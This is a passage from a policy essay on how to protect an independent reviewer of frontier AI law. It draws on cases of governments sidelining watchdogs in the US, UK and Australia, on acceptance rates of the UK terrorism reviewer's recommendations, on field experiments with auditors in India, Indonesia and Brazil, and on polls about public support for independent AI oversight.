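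This argument is respectable, but it would be unwise to design an office that relies on it. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* even though that decision, too, had protected officials with little executive power. Greater access to companies would also weaken an AI reviewer's claim to be only an adviser. A reviewer who could demand documents from OpenAI under threat of a fine would look more like an enforcer than the privacy board does.

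Congress has tried a weaker protection for inspectors general. The President may dismiss one but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing either. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued, partly because the President could give notice and dismiss them again. Having to give reasons may embarrass a president who cares what Congress thinks, but the requirement did not keep any of these inspectors in their jobs.

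Starr (2026), in *Guardrails for Democracy*, still looks to Congress to reinforce independent oversight. A safer option for Congress is to put the reviewer in the legislative branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a single 15-year term, and the President cannot end it alone. Congress cannot give its own officials the power to enforce laws, but a reviewer would not need it. The drawback is that intelligence agencies have long resisted the Government Accountability Office's requests for access and would probably resist this reviewer's too.

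A state could also create the office. *Slaughter* concerns the separation of powers within the federal government, so it does not stop California from protecting a reviewer of SB 53 from removal by the governor. That reviewer could examine developers' incident reports but would have no right to see CAISI's classified tests.

### United Kingdom: the borders inspector

The UK has no equivalent constitutional obstacle, since Parliament can protect an office however it likes. But Parliament did not protect the office of the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who examines how well the Home Office runs the border, asylum and visa systems.

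The UK Borders Act 2007 requires the inspector to report to the Home Secretary, who must put the report before Parliament but has no deadline for doing so. The Home Secretary may remove material that would harm national security or endanger someone. The first inspector, John Vine, published reports on the inspectorate's own timetable until 2014, when the Home Secretary, Theresa May, took control of the timing. The Home Office promised to publish within eight weeks. Because the promise was not legally binding, ministers faced no consequences when they broke it.

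David Neal, a former head of the Royal Military Police, became chief inspector in March 2021 for a three-year term. By February 2024 the Home Office was holding 15 of his reports, some of them since the previous spring. The reports covered subjects on which the government faced fierce criticism, including asylum.

Neal then told the *Daily Mail* about an inspection at London City Airport, where he believed border officers had failed to check many high-risk private flights. The Home Office rejected the claim and accused Neal of releasing misleading figures. On 20 February 2024, about a month before his term was due to end, it dismissed him, saying he had broken the terms of his appointment and lost the confidence of the Home Secretary, James Cleverly. A week later, Neal told MPs that he had been dismissed for doing his job.

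Nine days after the dismissal, the Home Office published 13 of the reports. The first report of the inquiry into the murder of Sarah Everard by a serving police officer came out the same day and dominated the news. Opposition politicians accused ministers of burying the 13 reports. As with the Australian budget, outsiders cannot prove the motive. Even without the other news, most journalists could not have read 13 reports properly in one day.

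A further report in late March found that the Home Office had issued 275 certificates, which employers need to sponsor foreign workers, for a care home that did not exist. By then ministers had introduced new restrictions on care workers' visas, and MPs had debated the subject without this directly relevant finding.

The post stayed empty until June. While it was vacant, Parliament passed the act declaring Rwanda a safe country for asylum seekers, a policy the inspectorate would normally have examined. Australia had also passed controversial laws while its Monitor's post was vacant. There is no proof that ministers in either country planned the vacancies, but a government in a hurry to pass laws has little reason to quickly appoint someone who may criticise them.

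Neal's case complicates Anderson's argument that a reviewer who is denied files can go to Parliament or the press. Neal went further and disclosed the contents of an unpublished report, which gave the Home Secretary grounds to dismiss him. The government had a reasonable point about confidentiality. If an AI reviewer gave a newspaper the details of a developer's unpublished safety tests, other developers would be slower to share theirs. But ministers had created the problem by failing to publish on time. A statute could guarantee the reviewer's right to tell anyone that a report is late or that access has been refused, while keeping the contents of reports confidential until publication.

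### Matching remedies to failures

Cutting funding is the one common way to weaken a reviewer that none of these three governments clearly used, but there is an Australian example from the same period. In its 2014 budget, the Abbott government announced that it would abolish the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which handles freedom of information and privacy. The bill stalled in the Senate and the office survived in law, but the government had already cut its funding. Its Canberra premises closed, and the commissioner, John McMillan, had to work from home.

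| Failure | Example | Legal remedy | Where lawmakers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late publication | Walker's report of December 2012; Neal's 15 reports | A deadline in ordinary days, after which the reviewer may publish | Australia has had a 30-day limit since December 2025, but ministers still publish; the US privacy board publishes its own reports |
| No reply | Walker's 21 recommendations | A duty to respond by a fixed date | The UK government must answer the Climate Change Committee's annual progress reports |
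| Vacancy | Australia in 2014; the UK in 2024 | A deadline for appointment, and a deputy who takes over automatically | Australia requires an appointment as soon as practicable; US board members may stay for up to a year after their terms |
| Dismissal | The US board in 2025; Neal | Listed grounds, or a vote of the legislature | Australia lists grounds; both Houses must normally agree to remove the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
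| Withheld funds | The Australian Information Commissioner in 2014 | A budget set by the legislature for several years | The UK's National Audit Office gets its budget through a parliamentary commission, though year by year |

Late publication is the easiest failure to fix. A court or a journalist can check whether a government met a publication deadline, and the government loses very little by agreeing to one in advance. The reviewer also needs the right to publish when the deadline passes, because otherwise a minister who misses it faces only embarrassment. For an AI law, 30 days seems reasonable. Some of Neal's reports waited eight months, and in that time a developer might replace the model that a report was about.

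A government could meet a duty to respond by sending an empty letter, but the duty would at least have forced the Australian government to say whether it rejected Walker's case against control orders before Parliament extended them. The duty could also cover developers, who could otherwise lawfully stay silent.

The protections against dismissal are harder to assess. No Australian government has tried to remove a Monitor before the end of a term, and no British government has asked Parliament to remove an Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The rules may have deterred these governments, or the governments may never have wanted to remove anyone. The best evidence comes from the United States, where weak rules failed to stop a determined president from dismissing reviewers, but that does not show that strong rules would have worked.

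Protection from dismissal also does less when a term is nearly over. If the law had forbidden Cleverly, the Home Secretary, to dismiss Neal, Neal would have stayed for only another month, and Cleverly could then have declined to reappoint him. LeBlanc, who had three years left, lost much more. A long, non-renewable term and protection from dismissal therefore work best together.

Under automatic succession, a deputy with the same clearance and powers would take over on the day a reviewer left. A minister would then gain much less from a dismissal or a slow appointment, because the reports would continue. Such a rule would have kept reviews going in Australia in 2014 and in Britain in 2024. The reviewer, rather than the minister, should choose the deputy, and the deputy would need the same protection from dismissal as the reviewer.

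## Counts of accepted recommendations

Case histories mostly cover dramatic recommendations, but much of what a reviewer asks for is routine, such as a clearer form or a missing set of statistics. A count of every recommendation the government accepted should therefore give a better idea of the reviewer's everyday influence. But these counts usually come from the government or the reviewer, and both have an interest in the result.

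### The British figures

David Anderson made 63 recommendations in nine reports during his first three years as reviewer, and by July 2014 he had made 73 in ten. He gives no overall acceptance rate, because he does not think counting acceptances can measure the office's worth. He reports that the Treasury promptly accepted and carried out all 12 of his recommendations on its procedures for freezing terrorist assets. Those 12 are 19% of the 63, and the full share must be higher because the Home Office accepted some of the others. But the 12 are an unusually easy case, since Anderson offers them as an example of technical matters, out of the public eye, on which the government "will simply do as it is advised".

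His successor, Max Hill, had a similar experience. In *Government responses to Max Hill QC’s previous reports*, he was pleased with the reply to all his recommendations on arrest and detention, but disappointed that ministers would not set any threshold for stopping travellers at ports.

The figures for Jonathan Hall are much better. Successive Home Secretaries gave a tally in their replies to his annual reports, from the UK Government's *Review of the operation of the terrorism acts in 2018* (2020) to Mahmood's letter of December 2025.

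| Year reviewed | Reply | Made | Accepted | Partly accepted | Undecided | Rejected | Share accepted in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | October 2020 | 28 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 54% |
| 2019 | February 2022 | 13 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 85% |
| 2020 | January 2023 | 17 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 65% |
| 2021 | February 2024 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| 2022 | November 2024 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
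| 2023 | December 2025 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 70% |
| Total | | 86 | 57 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 66% |

Home Secretaries therefore accepted about two-thirds of Hall's recommendations. The rate differed little by party, at 65% under the Conservatives and 70% under Labour. Ministers later accepted two of the three recommendations they had left undecided in 2020, and counting those would raise the overall rate to 69%.

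The department under review did this counting, but it seems to have done so honestly, since Hall sorts the ten recommendations from his report on 2023 in exactly the same way.

The two longest lists of recommendations had the lowest acceptance rates. Hall's first report included some ambitious proposals, such as letting bans on terrorist groups lapse unless ministers renewed them. The government had already refused a similar suggestion from Anderson. Hall asked for less in later reports. He may have learned what ministers would accept, or dealt with the biggest problems first.

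A reviewer can raise the acceptance rate by making less ambitious recommendations. Hall's report on 2024 makes nine. In eight he asks for data, analysis or an explanation, and in the other he asks the government to consider updating some guidance. If ministers accepted all nine, his acceptance rate would be 100%, but no terrorism statute would change. When the report came out in April 2026, the Home Office promised a reply "in due course" in its *Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026).

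A low score can also be used against the reviewer. In 2014 Tony Abbott, the Australian Prime Minister, reportedly gave as reasons for abolishing the Monitor's post that the Monitor had already reviewed all the relevant laws and that the previous government had ignored every recommendation. Those recommendations included the 21 that had received no answer. A reviewer who expects this argument has a reason to recommend only what ministers are likely to accept.

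### What "accepted" means

The ten recommendations in Hall's report on 2023 make a convenient example, because the same record produces very different rates:

| Definition of success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at least in part | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Accepted in full | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Specific changes accepted in full | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Specific changes completed by the date of the reply | 0 of 5 | 0% |

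Five of the ten recommendations were only that ministers meet, consult or consider something, and Mahmood accepted all five. One of these was the recommendation on AI and hate material, which she agreed to include in plans for a bill that does not yet exist. The other five were for specific actions. She accepted two in full, on statistics about sentence lengths and on rules for x-raying freight at ports. She accepted two in part and rejected one, on legal aid for people under TPIMs.

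The 0% is unfair to the government, which had published the report only five months earlier, but the 90% is too generous because it counts a promise to think about something the same as a rule change.

Partial acceptance can leave out the part that mattered most to the public. Hall recommended a public list of material that had broken terrorism law, so that technology companies would know what to remove. According to the Home Office's *Response to the 2021 annual report* (2024), ministers agreed to a list for the companies but would not publish it, because they feared that would-be terrorists would use it. That worry is sensible, but keeping the list private means outsiders cannot check what is on it.

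A government can fully accept a recommendation and still not carry it out for years. A temporary exclusion order controls how a terrorism suspect returns to Britain and can impose obligations afterwards. Hall recommended that each order should expire two years after the person's return, so that the obligations could last for the full two years. The Home Secretary accepted this in October 2020 and promised to change the law at the next suitable opportunity. Parliament then passed at least three acts that amended terrorism law. In November 2024 a different Home Secretary was still waiting for "an appropriate legislative opportunity". The change would have strengthened the government's powers, so the delay was probably due to inertia rather than hostility to Hall.

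Vague acceptance sometimes leads to action. In June 2012, Anderson recommended that the reviewer also cover the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008. The government accepted this "in principle" in March 2013, and Parliament made the change in 2015.

It is also hard to tell whether an accepted recommendation changed anything. Hall asked the police to make clear in training that their port powers do not authorise the use of journalistic or legally privileged material. Ministers accepted the recommendation, but the UK Government's *Response to the annual report on the operation of the terrorism acts* (2022) adds that officers had already been briefed on this in 2020. The recommendation itself may therefore have changed nothing, but Hall may have influenced the training earlier, because the briefing accompanied a new code of practice that he had commented on during drafting.

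Rejections can mislead too. The Home Office's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2023) reports that the police in Northern Ireland refused to stop considering public perception when choosing between terrorism and ordinary arrest powers. By April 2026 they had shown Hall draft guidance that officers should use the least severe arrest power where possible. Hall seems to have got much of what he wanted, but his recommendation still counts as rejected.

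Counts also give equal weight to advice that expands the state's powers and advice that limits them. The Home Office's *Response to the 2022 annual report* (2024) lists seven accepted recommendations. Five would widen police powers or the criminal law, or ask ministers to consider doing so. For example, one makes it easier for police to seize the flags of banned groups. The only recommendation ministers rejected would have ended the power to stop people without suspicion at the Northern Ireland land border. One report is a small sample, but its 70% acceptance rate is poor evidence that the reviewer restrains the government.

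### American benchmarks

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) checks what has happened to its own recommendations. In 2014 it made 22 in two reports on surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). The most important was to end the agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. Common Dreams (2015) reported that a year later the board listed this as not implemented, although legislation was on the way. Techdirt's *Privacy Board Says NSA Doesn't Know How Effective Its Collection Programs Are* quotes the board's finding, in the same assessment, that the administration had accepted "virtually all" of the recommendations in the other report.

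The board checked again in 2016 and concluded that agencies had carried out every recommendation "in full or in part" or had taken significant steps towards doing so, according to SC Magazine's *U.S. intelligence agencies update surveillance policies*. It also acknowledged that nine of the 22 were still in progress or only partly implemented, so agencies had completed at most 13, or 59%. The board later summarised the same record by saying that the government had addressed "most" of its recommendations.

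By 2016 Congress had ended the bulk collection of telephone records through the USA FREEDOM Act. A count that stopped in January 2015 would have included the board's best-known success among its failures. But the board cannot take all the credit, because Edward Snowden's leaks had already made the programme notorious.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works on a much larger scale. It made 1,833 new recommendations in the 2025 financial year (GAO, 2026). It normally judges itself by the share of its recommendations that agencies carry out within four years, which has usually been around three-quarters.

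That is a better measure than Hall's acceptance rate, because it counts recommendations that were carried out and allows time for the work. But many GAO recommendations concern accounting and management, which officials can often improve without a new law. The rate is much lower for the matters the GAO considers most urgent. According to the GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), the US Treasury had 34 priority recommendations open in June 2024 and had carried out four of them about a year later. At that pace, it would complete 16, or about 47%, in four years. The rate is probably lower partly because a list of open recommendations leaves out those the department found easy and has already carried out.

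### Advice that nobody counts

Some of a reviewer's most useful work produces no recommendation. After the London Bridge attack of 2017, the coroner suggested that ministers consider a new offence of possessing the most serious terrorist propaganda. Hall concluded that it would criminalise many people who had a morbid fascination with such material but no terrorist intent. In February 2022 the Home Secretary agreed not to create the offence for the time being. Hall was not the only influence, since prosecutors and the police had not seen a strong need for the offence either. But the Home Secretary's reply treats their view as part of his analysis, and his count of 11 accepted recommendations out of 13 for that year does not appear to include this advice.

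A reviewer of frontier AI law would have the same problem. If the reviewer persuaded ministers not to impose a useless testing duty, developers might save a lot of money, but the reviewer's acceptance rate would not change.

Anderson points out other difficulties with these counts. He addressed some recommendations to people outside the government, such as travellers whom the police had treated badly at ports, and advised them to complain. He fully expected ministers to reject others, such as his recommendation that people arrested under the Terrorism Act should be able to apply for bail. Ministers did reject it, but the question was also before the European Court of Human Rights, so there was still some point in putting the argument on record.

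### Citations as a second measure

Court citations can show influence that acceptance rates miss. More than 30 court cases between 2003 and early 2014 referred to the British reviewer's statistics, evidence or opinions, or about three a year. Anderson attributes this partly to the growing role of the courts in terrorism law and partly to barristers who were willing to look up his work. It is hard to say whether that rate is high without knowing how many other cases could have used the reports.

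A reviewer can also be cited without being followed. In 2013 the Supreme Court took Anderson's concerns about the legal definition of terrorism seriously, and quoted with approval his hope for a "root-and-branch review" of terrorism law. Less than nine years later, the Home Secretary was pleased that Hall considered the definition "practical and effective". Anderson's concerns had not become government policy despite the court's support, and Hall did not fully share them.

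Counts from Parliament, such as the 87 references to Anderson's evidence in the debates on secret hearings, are hard to compare over time for two reasons. Parliament used to debate the terrorism laws every year but has mostly stopped, and some earlier reviewers sat in the House of Lords.

Academic research on the office's influence started late. Blackbourn (2014), in *Evaluating the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*, noted that nobody had yet made a sustained attempt to evaluate either the office or Lord Carlile's performance in it. Blackbourn, de Londras and Morgan (2021), in *The Practice and Potential of Counter-Terrorism Review*, observe that the government calls its scrutiny of counter-terrorism "world-leading". A policy briefing from Bristol University Press judges counter-terrorism review "quite effective" at holding the government to account, but finds that structural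 problems, including the state's control of information, limit its impact. Hall's record fits the briefing's description, since ministers refused some of his recommendations but gave a reason for almost every refusal, which is a form of accountability.

### How much influence the figures support

The figures are compatible with a wide range of influence. At the low end, the reviewer improves statistics, guidance and procedures, and gets some credit for things officials were already doing. At the high end, the government does about two-thirds of what the reviewer asks, takes further advice in private and drops some bad ideas that would otherwise have become law. Ministers probably do not simply ignore the British reviewer, because they agreed to many small requests that they could have refused without political damage.

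The 40% from Hall's report on 2023 and the 59% from the American board are probably better guides for specific changes than the headline rates of 90% and 100%. Even these lower rates don't show what would have happened without a reviewer.

Researchers might be able to test the reviewer's influence by comparing terrorism law with people-smuggling law, which has no equivalent reviewer. Hall notes that a recent border security bill borrowed some terrorism offences for use against people-smuggling gangs. If ministers corrected faults sooner in the original terrorism offences than in the borrowed ones, that would be better evidence of influence than any acceptance rate, although terrorism law also gets more attention from courts and campaigners.

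## Field experiments on inspectors and published audits

A randomised experiment would be the best way to measure a reviewer's influence, but a country usually has one terrorism law and one reviewer, so there is nothing to randomise. Economists have run such experiments on inspectors of factories, village roads and town accounts. These inspectors have a simpler job than a reviewer, but they cover hundreds of places, so researchers can measure what changes when inspectors become more independent or their findings become public.

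### Who chooses and pays the inspector

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in its smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports, and no audit firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

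Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put them under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits. In the second year pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

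Towards the end, the engineers also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants still under the old rules. The table shows what share of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. A dishonest auditor would tend to choose a figure in this range because it shows compliance without attracting attention.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
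|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced false reports by about 80%, though the table shows that some auditors kept inventing figures.

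Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 15 of them in the second year, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them. So the terms of the job changed what the same firms reported. This weakens the case for the British tradition of relying on the reviewer's personal reputation. A person of good character is presumably harder to sway than a pollution auditor who charges low fees, but the experiment gives a reason to fix the terms of appointment as well.

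The experiment cannot show which part of the package worked, because every plant under the new rules got all of it. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since auditors could have taken the money and reported as before. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but this evidence is not experimental. A law that gave a reviewer secure pay and a fixed term but had nobody check the reviewer's facts would copy only part of what succeeded in Gujarat.

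Honest reports also reduced pollution somewhat. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old rules, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

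The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains why only the worst polluters responded. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Better information changed behaviour where it made a severe penalty more likely, but a reviewer cannot impose penalties.

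### Audits and public meetings in Indonesia

Village officials in Indonesia faced less legal risk. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. Government auditors normally inspected about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts, village officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely audit the project and read out the results at an open village meeting.

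To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig holes in the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel each road contained. They also collected local prices and wages, and Olken compared the likely cost of each road with what the village said it spent. About 28% of spending was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit and 19% in villages with one. The estimated effect varies with the statistical method, and Olken settles on a reduction of about eight percentage points.

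The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to produce the effect. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages already audited once during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their first audit.

The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or missing receipts, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Officials probably worried more about embarrassment and losing votes. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Their situation is closer to an independent reviewer's than that of the Gujarat audits, because much of their effect came from publicity. The comparison is imperfect, because a village head has to live among the people who heard the report, and the village could also lose future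 funding.

Olken cautiously suggests that nepotism replaced some of the theft. The auditors did not check who got jobs on the road, and in villages facing an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on it. An AI developer could respond similarly to a reviewer who checked its incident reports, by classifying fewer events as incidents. The reviewer would therefore need to read some records of events that the developer had decided not to report.

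Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the spending themselves. In some villages, chosen separately at random, the research team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Some invitations came with an anonymous comment form. The invitations alone raised attendance by about 40%, and people discussed corruption more often. But missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

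The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points, but had no effect on missing materials, which were most of the cost. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their own pay, but a villager who asked about the gravel would take a risk for everyone else's benefit. Public hearings on an AI law might have the same problem. Developers would come to complain about compliance costs, while few people would come to talk about a small risk they share with millions of others.

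Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on this experiment and reached a more hopeful conclusion about monitoring by villagers. They found that encouraging participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in audited villages. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when a credible auditor is already doing it. This supports Anderson's concern that review can act as a veil, although the audits themselves reduced theft.

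### Publishing audits before an election

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Each audit took a team of 10 to 15 people about ten days. The government then put a summary online and gave it to the media.

In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan used the lottery to test whether publishing audit findings affected the October 2004 local elections. They studied 373 municipalities whose mayors were in their first term and could stand again. The government audited 205 of them before the election and the other 168 afterwards. Since the lottery decided the order, the second group shows how similar mayors did when voters had not seen the findings.

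Publication made little difference on average. Mayors whose audits were published before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win re-election, a gap that could be due to chance. The audits' findings mattered much more. When auditors reported two corrupt violations, publication lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by seven points, and with three violations it lowered it by almost 14. Local radio strengthened the effect in both directions. In a town with one station, publishing an audit with two violations lowered the mayor's chance by 11 points, while publishing a clean audit raised it by 17.

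Voters seem to have expected some corruption and punished only mayors who turned out to be more corrupt than they had thought. The lottery did not decide which towns had radio stations or corrupt mayors, so these more detailed results are less certain than the average effect. But they remained when the researchers controlled for education, population and political competition.

A reviewer's report would likewise have the most effect when it surprised people and the media covered it. Anderson's reports on port powers got little publicity until the Miranda affair.

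Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that Brazilian mayors who could seek re-election misappropriated 27% less than those who could not. The two groups may differ in other ways, because their terms were not assigned at random. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that publicity would influence an AI developer's executives as it might influence a mayor, since voters cannot remove executives.

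### What happened after the audits

By February 2015, Brazil had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. A lottery chose the municipalities, and some were drawn more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compares these with municipalities audited for the first time. Auditors found about 8% less corruption in the municipalities they had audited before. Corruption also fell by 7.5% when the government audited an additional neighbouring municipality, provided there were local media to spread the news.

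The threat of prosecution seems to have mattered more than elections. An audit raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or the conviction of a mayor, by 20%. Avis and colleagues modeled how mayors decide whether to steal and attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences. A version of their paper from five months earlier attributed 94% to consequences other than losing an election. The share depends on the model, but elections explain only a minority of the fall in both versions.

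Avis and colleagues describe two other studies that help show when audits work. In 2009 the Brazilian government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of their purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%, so a higher risk of inspection changed behaviour in Brazil, as it had in Indonesia. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before an election also reduced corruption, but the improvement faded in later rounds. The Puerto Rican audits were not random, so politicians could predict them. The British reviewer's annual report is just as predictable, so an AI reviewer would do well to choose some developers' files at random and without notice.

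The repeat audits in Brazil, however, found no reduction in mismanagement, which covers administrative and procedural failings. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that the same audits mostly had no effect on appointed officials. The only short-run improvement was in managerial practices, and it lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities.

The two papers' findings on management differ somewhat, but neither is very encouraging for supporters of an AI reviewer. The audits did least to reduce management failures, and a frontier AI law is more likely to fail in that way, through a badly chosen threshold or a shortage of engineers, than through theft of funds.

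### Which results apply to a reviewer of AI law

The inspectors in these studies mostly checked facts against fixed standards. An engineer can prove an auditor wrong by measuring a factory's smoke again, but no measurement can do the same for a reviewer's opinion that a computation threshold is too high. The 80% fall in false reports is therefore weak evidence of how sound a reviewer's judgements would be.

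Some of a reviewer's work is factual, however, such as checking whether a developer's internal log contains serious incidents that the developer failed to report. For this work, an AI law could copy Gujarat quite closely by having a second cleared team recheck a random fifth of the files and publish how often the reviewer had made a mistake. This would cost more than checking a factory, but a reviewer who expected the recheck would have less reason to accept a developer's summary without reading the underlying records.

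The finding about who chooses and pays the inspector is the most likely to carry over to the reviewer, because it depends on the inspector's incentives and not on pollution. The ministry is the reviewer's equivalent of the factory owner. The finding also applies to the technical evidence a reviewer would rely on, since developers largely choose their own outside evaluators. The same question would arise for the licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act.

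The Gujarat findings may apply less to AI evaluators, who belong to a small field where a reputation for leniency would spread quickly, whereas Gujarat had dozens of little-known audit firms competing on price. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but they point out that recent American experience suggests this incentive is not enough without regulatory oversight.

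The results on behaviour apply less well to an independent reviewer. Factories, village heads and mayors all had something to lose if an inspector reported the truth, because someone other than the inspector could punish them. A reviewer's findings could have a similar effect if a regulator could fine developers for unreported incidents that the reviewer uncovered. The findings would probably change behaviour much less if the law relied on voluntary promises. Ministers also face voters, but voters can judge a mayor who steals school funds much more easily than a minister who sets a threshold in the wrong place.

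## Evidence on public trust

Audits changed behaviour in Indonesia and Brazil partly because officials worried about voters, and voters can react only to findings they have heard of and believe. People might want someone independent to watch over AI but never learn that such a person exists, or they might know about the reviewer and still reject the verdict. Polls show much more about what people want than about what they know or what would change their minds.

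### Whether people want independent oversight

Holmes (2026), a peer who wants Parliament to create an AI Authority, puts public support for an independent regulator at 89%. The figure comes from a late 2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that favours stronger AI regulation. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, describes the same result as 89% saying it was important that AI is regulated independently, with only 1% saying it was "not at all" important.

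Someone could agree with that and still not want a new regulator, because existing regulators are independent too. It is also easy to agree with, since respondents give up nothing by doing so. In the same poll, 89% wanted companies to hold back AI products until they had proved them safe, and 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt harmful ones. But respondents did not agree with everything, as only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

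Another survey, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asks who should be responsible for making sure AI is used safely. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 41% chose an independent regulator (*How do people feel about AI?*, 2023). People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to choose the companies. The researchers repeated the survey in late 2024 with 3,513 UK residents, and 58% chose an independent regulator, according to NatCen, a British social research organisation. Over the same period, the share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72% (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025).

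The 58% is probably a better guide than the 89% to how many people would choose an independent regulator over the alternatives. Both figures show that the idea is popular.

American results also depend on the question. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, and that the question mentioned that standards might slow development. In 2025, Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% wanted the government to test them and 37% wanted the companies to do it themselves.

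Support looks weaker when people have to say whom they trust. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an October poll that asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency with 33% and AI companies with 21%. But more than half of respondents did not pick the experts even with three choices, and 17% trusted nobody on the list.

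Attitudes to government are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. Yet MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harris poll for Harvard wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. People may dislike their current government but like the idea of an agency that neither party controls. They might see a reviewer whom a minister chooses and pays as more like the government than like an independent expert.

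The questions in these polls were mostly about regulators and safety tests, not about a reviewer who only reads files and publishes reports. Many respondents wanted a body that could take a harmful product off the market, and they might be disappointed by a reviewer who could only recommend doing so.

### Whether people know that a reviewer exists

A pollster could measure awareness by showing people a list of offices, including the reviewer of terrorism legislation, and asking which they recognise. The list should also include an invented office, to identify people who claim to recognise everything. Questions about what kind of regulator people would like do not measure awareness.

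There is some indirect evidence from Prevent, the UK programme that tries to steer people away from terrorism before they commit a crime. In 2020 the consultancy Crest Advisory published a survey of British Muslims, the group most often discussed in arguments about Prevent. More than half had not heard of the programme, although it had been controversial for over a decade. The person who reviews terrorism law is presumably less well known than Prevent.

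Public awareness of a reviewer probably also comes in bursts, as it did for Anderson's work on port powers after the Miranda affair. An AI reviewer might be unknown until a model caused an accident, then have the attention of millions of people for a few days. Most of them would not have heard of the office before, so the reviewer's record would mean little to them unless journalists explained it.

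### Whether a verdict changes what people believe

*If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) reports a July 2004 experiment with 474 UK citizens. Participants read a realistic news story in which the Department of Health had approved a fictional medicine, Nerpo, and then been slow to withdraw it.

In one experiment, participants read a story about a minister, and some also read that the minister had appointed a senior judge to lead a public inquiry. These participants held the minister just as responsible as the others did, so the inquiry did not protect the minister from blame, at least in this story.

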